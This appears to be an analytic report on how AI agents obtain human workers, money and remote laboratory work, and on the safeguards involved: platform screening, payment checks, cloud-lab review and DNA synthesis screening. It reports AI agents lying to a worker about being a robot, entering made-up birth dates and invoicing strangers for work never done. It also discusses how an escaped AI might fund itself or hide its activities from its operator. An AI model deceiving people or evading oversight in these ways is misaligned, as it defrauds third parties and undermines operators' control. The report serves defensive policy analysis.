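The store depended on Luna as well. When two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorized it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

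### Luna fires an employee

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed one of the three employees, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook Luna had written required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. But Luna had lost the handbook from its memory and kept forgiving the employee.

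Andon Labs staff intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for the rules and then to consider whether the worker was right for the job. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after more prompting. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had suggested delivering the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

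So "AI fires human" overstates what happened. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. The company then replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. Luna was less cautious about finding a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and might not have been qualified, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

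The employee had also ignored Luna outright. Luna first approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew its approval, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the store with nobody in it. A boss that can only send messages, speak by phone and watch the security cameras can't physically stop an employee from leaving. A colleague who stayed on told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, with a supervisor who was "a damn near non-entity".

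Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer throughout and guaranteed their pay and legal protections. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the principle behind this guarantee, that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Andon Labs staff also sorted out personnel problems, such as what to pay people for shifts Luna had cancelled. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said major decisions went to a board for approval.

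Luna showed that an agent can find, interview and direct employees when a company provides the lease, permits and payroll. The store is limited evidence about a misaligned AI, however, because Luna has never had to do this while hiding from that company. An AI that wanted employees without its operator's knowledge would have to find another person or firm to employ them, who would then know about the arrangement. Gig work avoids this problem, but the AI would get a stranger who does the job once instead of a trained employee who comes back the next day.

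### Strangers working for a distant government

People were taking orders from strangers online well before AI agents could give them. In recent years, people across Europe have set fires and damaged property for Russian handlers they knew only through messages. CSIS counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though not all involved recruits like these.

One of the best documented cases is from London, where a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton that held supplies for Ukraine in March 2024. Dylan Earl had organized the arson for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization he had been in touch with online. Police arrested him about three weeks later, before he could carry out other attacks he was planning.

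According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Earl and a second organizer pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others of arson. The jury also convicted a man who had known about a plan and not told the police. It acquitted the man accused of driving the others to the warehouse, who said he hadn't known what they were going to do. None of the defendants was from Wagner. In October 2025 the court sentenced the six convicted men to between seven and 17 years in prison.

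People can help carry out a plot without ever knowing about it. In July 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire in courier networks in Germany, Poland and Britain after couriers had handled them like any others. Lithuanian prosecutors, who link the attacks to Russian military intelligence, announced in 2025 that they had 15 suspects.

North Korea has used American residents for a less violent purpose. Its IT workers take remote jobs at US companies under false identities and need someone in the United States to keep the company laptops, so that the workers seem to be there. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona. The Justice Department says she helped the workers get jobs at 309 US companies, and that the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. When FBI agents searched her home in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops.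 In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

In a message quoted in the indictment, Chapman worried that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents, but she carried on. Others were involved in similar schemes. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. That November it announced guilty pleas from four more Americans and a Ukrainian, in schemes that had affected more than 136 US companies.

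These cases suggest that being unable to meet people would not by itself stop an AI from finding helpers. Some people acted for money alone, even when the work was obviously illegal. But Russia and North Korea had experienced staff, large budgets and, in the London case, a local organizer who recruited the others. An AI would have to acquire these or manage without them.

The courts could punish the helpers but not the people who gave the orders. Arrests might not deter an AI, but it would lose the people it was relying on, and police could trace it through any messages they recovered. A handler in Moscow can keep working after being traced, but a data-center AI could be switched off by the operator of its servers.

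### Screening jobs on the platform

A platform can check for harmful jobs before any worker sees them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as a search for wording typical of fraud, and ran them on their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and only one was a false positive.

This result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote them after reading and labeling the same listings, so the rules should fit those listings well, and they didn't count obvious spam or test posts as mistakes. New listings would be harder to screen, especially if the poster wanted to avoid notice. Even so, RentAHuman didn't appear to have any such screening in February. Listings that openly asked for fraud stayed up, and several had the site's "certified" badge.

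Abusive jobs appeared on work platforms before AI requesters did. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved some kind of abuse. That figure isn't directly comparable with their own, but it suggests platforms would have reason to screen jobs even if no AI ever posted one.

Text screening can catch a job that looks harmful on its face, but even better rules won't catch an ordinary errand with a harmful purpose, because it reads like any other errand. A requester can also go elsewhere. The smaller markets built for AI requesters were nearly empty when YeckehZaare checked them in May and again in August, so RentAHuman was nearly the only one. But Luna didn't need a special market, because it could advertise on Indeed as any other shop would.

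### Telling workers that the employer is an AI

A worker who knows that a requester is an AI might ask different questions, or decline. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A misaligned AI might not comply, and asking it may not help, since GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker who asked that it was not a robot.

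The platform is in a better position to tell workers. RentAHuman's server assigns each listing an identifier that depends on how the requester logged in, so the site can identify listings that came through the programmatic channels, whatever the requester claims. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing this to workers, together with accurate labels. The label would miss software that operates a web browser, would also appear on jobs from people who use scripts, and wouldn't reveal what a job was for. It would still be more informative than a field that reads "human" in 300 of 303 cases.

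### Employment law

Employment law assumes there is an employer whom an inspector can visit and a worker can sue. When Swedish labor authorities looked into a Stockholm café run by Mona, another Andon Labs agent, they had a company to inspect. The café passed, according to Petersson. Every rule about wages, hours and unfair dismissal applies to Andon Labs in the same way whether a person or an AI draws up the schedule.

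Some lawmakers want a person to make the most serious decisions about workers. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Luna's dismissal of the late employee might well have been legal under either rule, since people at Andon Labs reviewed it.

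These laws protect workers from bad management. They might also expose a misaligned AI, because an employer has to keep records and answer questions. But they do much less for someone who takes a one-off job from a stranger. On RentAHuman, 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" in February had no filled places. One of the researchers did a small task there as a test, sent in the proof and never heard back. With no employer on record, a worker in that position would have trouble identifying whom to complain about.

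### Workers' own judgment

Workers are good at catching obviously foolish instructions. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the Stockholm café, which has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026). They later put up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers Mona's strangest orders.

The baristas knew the kitchen, had coworkers to laugh with and risked nothing by objecting. A stranger given a single task has none of these advantages, and some strangers don't object even when the task looks wrong. On RentAHuman, for example, one of the listings that both coders classed as account fraud drew 87 applications, three times the site's median.

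## Money and payment systems

Most of the people in the previous section worked for pay, as would the couriers, laboratories and repair crews that an AI might want to use. Money is an unusually general intermediary. The same $1,000 can hire a painter, a print shop or a cloud provider, so an AI with money doesn't need to know in advance which actuator it will want. An AI without money could still persuade people to help for free, but it would lose access to nearly every commercial supplier.

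### How an agent pays for something

Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI agent to reorder paper bags for at most $80. Several companies published standards for such purchases in 2025, including Google's AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a card purchase would go roughly like this if the owner wasn't there to approve the final order:

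1. The owner already has a bank account and a card. The bank checked the owner's identity when it opened the account, and the owner remains the account holder throughout.
2. The agent drafts an open mandate, a statement of what it may buy and for how much. The owner reads and signs it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. The mandate includes the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.
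3. The agent fills a basket at a shop, and the shop returns a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact order. The credential provider, which supplies the owner's payment details, checks the order against the owner's limits before releasing a credential.
5. The shop makes its own check that the agent may buy these items. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential covers this order.
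6. The card network passes the request to the owner's bank, which approves or refuses it. The banks usually settle up a day or more later.
7. A courier delivers the bags.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must check orders, even at a company that uses a language model to handle the conversation. These checks compare an order with the owner's limits but can't establish what the goods are for. A misaligned agent with a generous mandate could therefore do harm without exceeding it.

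The standard adds to the card system without replacing it. According to PayPal, the card issuer and the network learn from the payment mandate that an agent is involved and whether a human was present, while the payment takes its usual route. Ifrim also expects the networks to keep authorization, clearing and settlement, although card issuers will have to learn what normal agent behavior looks like.

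### Bank transfers and digital currencies

With a bank transfer, the payer's bank sends money straight to the payee's account, often within seconds, and the payer may struggle to get it back. According to Freshfields (2026), UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment, which usually means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers these rules a poor fit for AI agents that make many payments on someone's behalf. Agent payments in the EU were still at the pilot stage in March 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026).

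Digital currencies depend less on banks. A stablecoin is a token on a shared ledger that is meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Anyone with the private key can spend it without a bank's approval. Identity checks happen mainly where people exchange tokens for ordinary money, which most landlords and couriers still want. AP2's roadmap includes real-time bank transfers and digital currencies. Eco, a stablecoin company, lists x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments, as a way to settle purchases alongside cards and bank transfers.

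Financial companies have also started building accounts for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International that an agent can use within set permissions. Ant verifies the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can intervene. Ant also promises to cover all losses if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. In the same month, September 2026, the OCC, a US bank regulator, conditionally approved three new trust banks, which PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) connects with stablecoins and agents.

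The law has not yet adapted to payments made by AI agents. Existing systems require a payment order to be traceable to a clear instruction from an account holder, and that link weakens when an agent makes the decision, according to Payment Expert's (2026) summary of work by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) lists liability among the open questions.

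### What AI agents have earned

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of item costs, and a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

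Another AI, added as chief executive to impose discipline, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It was also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

Claudius could create payment links for customers, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a human before every purchase. Staff also restocked Andon Labs' seven vending machines for a fee when the agents running them asked, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Petersson, the company's co-founder, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could run a vending machine much better than AI.

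Shops with staff and rent have done worse. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna expected its shop to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September, five months after the opening, that the shop was making losses. The Stockholm café run by Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that on many days the AI model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

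Results are much better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 rankings with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. In CEO-Bench, a Princeton test, a model runs a simulated startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Most models went bankrupt, but Claude Fable 5 ended its better run with $47 million, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026).

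The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which involved real customers. Three models each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required delivery within 24 hours.

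All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $698, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. Its funeral-program business took in $338 from two sales and still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost only $89 per business. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays Andon Labs' comment that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

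Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either, so this is weak evidence about what the models could earn in a year. But it suggests that finding customers is harder than the simulations imply. Every sale came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with looser rules, in which seven agents were given $300 and a computer each and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Most of them chose to sleep for much of the time, one for over 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The agent had quickly found another intermediary after losing the first, but all the invoices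 were void before the agents earned anything from them.

### Whether an AI could pay for itself

A misaligned AI that had escaped its developer's control would need money to pay for its servers as well as to act. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by the evaluation group METR, found no decisive barrier to a population of self-copying AIs growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. METR allowed for illegal income, noting that even 5% of the existing market in business email fraud would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

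That figure shows how much money criminals take, and an AI might not be able to take a similar share. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute used a benchmark called RepliBench to test the separate skills involved in self-replication. The best models of the time could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Today's models are far more capable, so both studies are mainly useful as history.

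In the 2026 trials, Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $2,800 of model time, or $133 per agent per day, while Fable's businesses in Andon Labs' trial each took in about $44 a day before advertising and other expenses. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models, and an AI with a stolen copy of its own weights would pay for hardware instead of a developer's retail prices. Even so, current agents don't seem close to supporting themselves through legitimate business, at least over a few days.

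But an AI could pay for an actuator without making a profit, by spending money its operator gave it or by stealing. The $15,000 that Andon Labs handed out would have covered 600 jobs at the median pay on RentAHuman in February. Poor business results therefore limit how long an AI could fund itself more than they limit its one-time purchases.

### Disturbing markets instead of buying things

An AI that trades in financial markets might cause harm without buying anything physical. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of similar AI models could make markets move together more. It also noted that misaligned AI systems that don't stay within legal and ethical limits could harm financial stability. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned more specifically that trading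 models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. The IMF also lists correlated behavior among the risks of using AI agents in payments.

A falling share price is a change in records, not a physical effect. It can lead to a factory closing if it worries a lender, but that involves decisions by many people. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points. Most of the loss reversed within minutes, so few people outside finance had time to change what they were doing.

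A payment failure affects people faster. In June 2018 a faulty switch in a Visa data center caused about 5.2 million card payments across Europe to fail. Shops had goods to sell, but many customers couldn't pay for them. An AI that deliberately caused such an outage would have little control over who went without what. The disruption might help an AI that wanted to cause general harm or a distraction, but it wouldn't accomplish a specific task.

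Moving a large market would also take more than the $300 or $1,000 that agents had in the trials. An AI that already trades for a big financial firm is the more plausible concern. Exchanges have a defense that works no matter who is trading. US stock markets stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, as they did four times in March 2020.

### Screening, monitoring and freezing

Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account, a process called "know your customer". Software then flags payments that are unusual for that customer, and staff review the alerts and report suspicious payments to the authorities. A bank, a court or the issuer of a digital currency can also freeze funds.

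The cost of these checks is modest. GAO examined 11 American banks in 2020 and found that the direct cost of complying with anti-money-laundering law was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

The checks don't catch much. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Europol found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports. Both figures are old, and the first is very rough because nobody can measure undetected laundering. Neither counts criminals whom the checks deterred.

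Some banks have done little of this monitoring. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored over six years.

Freezing works better when a victim complains quickly. The FBI's recovery team acted on about 3,000 such reports in 2024 and froze roughly two thirds of the money at stake. Digital currencies can be frozen too. In 2023 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $225 million that investigators had linked to scams in Southeast Asia. But someone first has to notice a problem, and nobody complains about an ordinary purchase from a willing seller.

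Agents make payments harder to screen because the usual checks assume that a human explicitly approves each one, as Biometric Update explains. Some in the industry propose "know your agent" checks, which would verify both the agent and the authority its user gave it. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, told the FSB in a consultation response that even a well-resourced card network can check payments only inside its own network, and that agents' payments routinely leave it.

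An identity check also can't establish who controls an account. The North Korean IT workers in Chapman's scheme used the identities of 68 real Americans, and a person who willingly let an AI use their account would pass every check with their real identity. Weaker checks rely on the applicant's word. During Andon Labs' trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one, calling it "a false statement about identity".

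## Laboratories that run experiments by remote order

Customers can also buy laboratory work, which few gig workers could do at home. They send instructions over the internet and get back data, or sometimes a material. A data-center AI could use such a service to test ideas about biology or chemistry that it can't settle by calculation.

### Contract labs, cloud labs and self-driving labs

A contract research organization is a company that does laboratory work for others. It may own many machines, but Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* points out that these companies still rely heavily on skilled human labor. Their scientists read the order, plan the work and do much of it by hand, so they usually learn a lot about what the customer is trying to achieve.

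In a cloud lab, the customer specifies an experiment in software and robots do most of the handwork. At Strateos, an American cloud lab that the Guardian described in 2022, magnetic conveyor belts took samples to the right workstation and robot arms loaded them. Staff still prepare the materials, maintain the machines and help new customers turn an experiment into instructions the robots can follow.

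In a self-driving laboratory, software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. A cloud laboratory is one that customers use remotely. A lab can be both, but a university could also have a self-driving lab that takes no outside orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) gives "self-driving labs" and "cloud laboratories" as alternative names for autonomous laboratories. People still set a self-driving lab's goal, decide which materials it may use, and keep it stocked and repaired.

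### A plate of glowing protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud lab in Boston, published an experiment in February 2026 that combined the two ideas. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design more. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives enough detail to follow one harmless order, for a plastic plate with 384 small wells, from request to result.

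Most of the human work came before the robots started. Ginkgo's staff grew bacteria and broke them open to get the cell extract that assembles the protein. They also had another company produce the DNA template in bulk, prepared the stock solutions, and wrote the robots' instructions. GPT-5 then proposed 78 different mixtures, each to be tested in four wells, with the remaining wells reserved for controls and reference samples. Software checked the design, and staff loaded the ingredients and empty plates.

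Each of Ginkgo's carts holds one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. The machines then filled each well with 20 microliters of liquid, less than half a drop, and kept the plate warm for about a day. Next, they measured how brightly each well glowed. The protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. Software sent the measurements back to GPT-5, and staff cleared away the used materials.

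Software detected some problems that people had to fix, as with the foaming samples at Genentech. During the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several that the machines dispensed inaccurately or that left solids at the bottom. The median variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

Other orders start with the customer's own material. R&D World describes scientists shipping samples to a cloud lab and submitting their protocols online, without visiting. These orders also depend on a courier and someone to unpack the samples.

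### What GPT-5 did and what people did

The six-month project aimed to make the protein more cheaply. Its best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe at $698, and made 27% more protein per liter. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues attribute those totals to the whole project and count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds alone. Both counts are far above the 1,231 mixtures behind the previous record, a comparison Buntz makes in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026).

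Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people at the two companies chose the problem after discussing several, and that humans also set the limits within which GPT-5 would design experiments. GPT-5 often asked for ingredients that weren't on its list. Staff bought the ones they could find, but most of the enzymes it wanted were not for sale.

Ginkgo's staff also wrote every protocol that the robots ran. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 out of this work because they wanted it to explore mixtures rather than debug machines. GPT-5 could vary the contents of the wells, but it couldn't tell the robots to do a new kind of experiment.

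The record depended on manual work. The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes, and Smith and colleagues describe running tube tests by hand. In the robots' much smaller wells, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein per liter. The researchers think this is probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in a plate.

GPT-5's share of the credit for the saving is hard to determine. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract at about the same time. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of Jewett's main savings, replacing expensive ingredients with cheaper ones, before it saw the paper.

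### What the software checked

Before any plate reached the robots, a program checked its layout, its controls, the volume of each ingredient and whether that ingredient was in stock. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as were needed, because some would fail. Two of the 480 plates the lab ran had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed amount of a required ingredient to make room for others, which overfilled the wells. The team tightened the check so that this couldn't happen again. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, so the plate made no protein.

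The error rate below 1% covers only the designs that passed the check. The check tested whether the robots could carry out a design, not whether the result might be dangerous. That hardly mattered here, because people had already chosen the protein and approved the ingredients, but a lab that accepted arbitrary experiments would need a separate safety review.

### How far the result generalizes

OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that improving protocols and handling ingredients required human oversight. Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of the twelve appeared in a standard laboratory test and nine in another. The researchers concluded that some proteins might need further work on the recipe.

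The task also suited robots unusually well because it consisted of thousands of nearly identical mixtures, each of which a machine could score by its brightness. For a one-off experiment, programming the robots may take longer than doing the work by hand. In spring 2026, experts interviewed by Teran (2026) in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* described cloud labs as largely "monomodular", meaning that they can automate particular workflows but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. They expected closer links between AI agents and laboratory equipment within six to 18 months, so their description may not hold for long.

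A misaligned AI with GPT-5's access to Ginkgo's lab could have quickly run thousands of experiments without anyone looking closely at each one, but only with mixtures of approved ingredients. Anything else would have required a person to buy an ingredient or write a protocol, and that person would have known far more about the purpose than a courier knows about a parcel. If AI systems start writing the protocols too, fewer people will have that knowledge, and staff might load materials for an experiment that nobody at the lab had designed or read.

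### How many cloud labs there are

Lee, Persaud and colleagues describe 15 cloud lab organizations worldwide in *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*, a 2025 survey for the research organization RAND. The writer Rob Reid gave a higher estimate of "dozens, maybe a hundred" on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, where he called cloud labs a major emerging source of biological risk. The survey may have missed some, but it would have had to miss most of them for Reid's upper figure to be right.

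Even 15 may be too high for this purpose, because most of those organizations seem to run their labs for their own use. In early 2026 an outside scientist or startup had only a handful to choose from, mainly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. Strateos was already shifting to installing its software at customers' sites. The count is higher if it includes companies that offer one specialized service, such as testing proteins, but those companies can't run whatever experiment a customer sends them.

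A cloud lab's staff also have to establish whether their instruments can run a customer's experiment, then help the customer write it in the lab's own software. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, which would pay for 10,000 jobs at the median rate on RentAHuman. The agents in Andon Labs' November trial had $1,000 per business. Emerald's price may be reasonable for a drug company, and R&D World notes that a cloud lab subscription often costs less than a single piece of laboratory equipment.

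Public money could increase the number of cloud labs. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) summarizes a bill that would direct the National Science Foundation to set up a national network of them. The network would give researchers access to better instruments and produce biological data for training AI models. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both houses of Congress.

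For now, the few commercial cloud lab providers are nearly a chokepoint for automated experiments, but not for laboratory work in general. Contract research organizations also take remote orders and are often better suited to one-off projects, so rules written only for cloud labs would miss much of the work that customers can order remotely.

### Checking customers and reviewing orders

A laboratory can check who its customers are, as a bank does. It can also examine an order more closely, because it has to know what an experiment involves before running it, while a bank can process a payment knowing only the amount and the two parties. The lab's scientists can ask what the customer hopes to learn, and they are likely to notice if the answer doesn't fit the request.

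According to Softnews, cloud labs say they review every planned experiment and have systems to flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous. They also argue that monitoring is easier in a cloud lab than in a traditional one, because software records everything. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, was more cautious, observing that the labs say they work only with trusted partners but are also very keen to open up their market.

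The staff take the review seriously partly because they work around the machines and handle what comes out of them. A provider with few customers can also talk to each one, but it might stop doing so if it had thousands, or if AI agents submitted orders all night. Reviewers would then have to rely more on software, and an experienced scientist's judgment is much harder to automate than a check on volumes.

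SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that the cloud lab business model makes export controls harder to apply. These controls work most simply when a machine or material crosses a border, but customers abroad can use a cloud lab's machines without the machines leaving the country.

Much of this checking depends on the laboratory's own policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a program that covers certain biological agents and toxins. Other laws, federal guidance and self-governance cover the rest.

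### Screening orders for DNA

Much biological research requires custom-made DNA. The customer sends a sequence as text, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. The company can therefore stop an order before the DNA exists, which is why governments have paid more attention to DNA suppliers than to cloud labs.

To screen an order, the supplier verifies the customer and uses software to compare the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA that experts have linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags an order, the supplier can refuse it, report it or ask the customer to explain it. A flag doesn't prove bad intent, because researchers who develop vaccines and tests have good reasons to work with such sequences.

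Nucleic acid screening began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organizations started working on ways to prevent misuse. Screening software for DNA companies followed in the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, later agreed on a common protocol for screening both orders and customers.

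Not all DNA providers have adopted voluntary screening. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicizing it. But with so many providers, DNA synthesis is not yet much of a chokepoint, even if a few large companies handle a big share of the orders. It would become one only if nearly all providers followed similar rules.

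### The new federal policy

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab.

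To qualify, a supplier must put orders through a screener verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will test screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their checks. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

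A university that commits a violation can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Administrators therefore have a reason to watch what their laboratories order, including anything an AI agent orders for them.

But the policy won't be in full force until October 2027, and it applies only to those who take federal research money. Suppliers with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, though they don't have to, and those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that a future administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's part in it depends on available funding.

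### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would extend mandatory screening beyond federally funded buyers. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day. A related House bill followed on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

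Congress has passed neither bill. Both will lapse if still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and get the result enacted early in the next Congress. NTI's version would cover every supplier, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer receives federal money.

Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced the letter in June. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, because those that pay for screening now compete with others that don't.

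Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. She is more hopeful about the effect abroad, where screening could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

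### Why a list may not be enough

The main criticism of list-based screening is that a list contains only what people already know about. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that static lists are a poor defense if AI makes new organisms easy to design. It judged this capability to be well beyond the AI systems of the time, but possibly closer than it seemed. Teran reports a similar objection to the Senate bill from analysts who think comparing orders with known sequences may miss a design that works the same way but has a different sequence. NIST has also warned that current tools might not detect some AI-designed sequences of concern.

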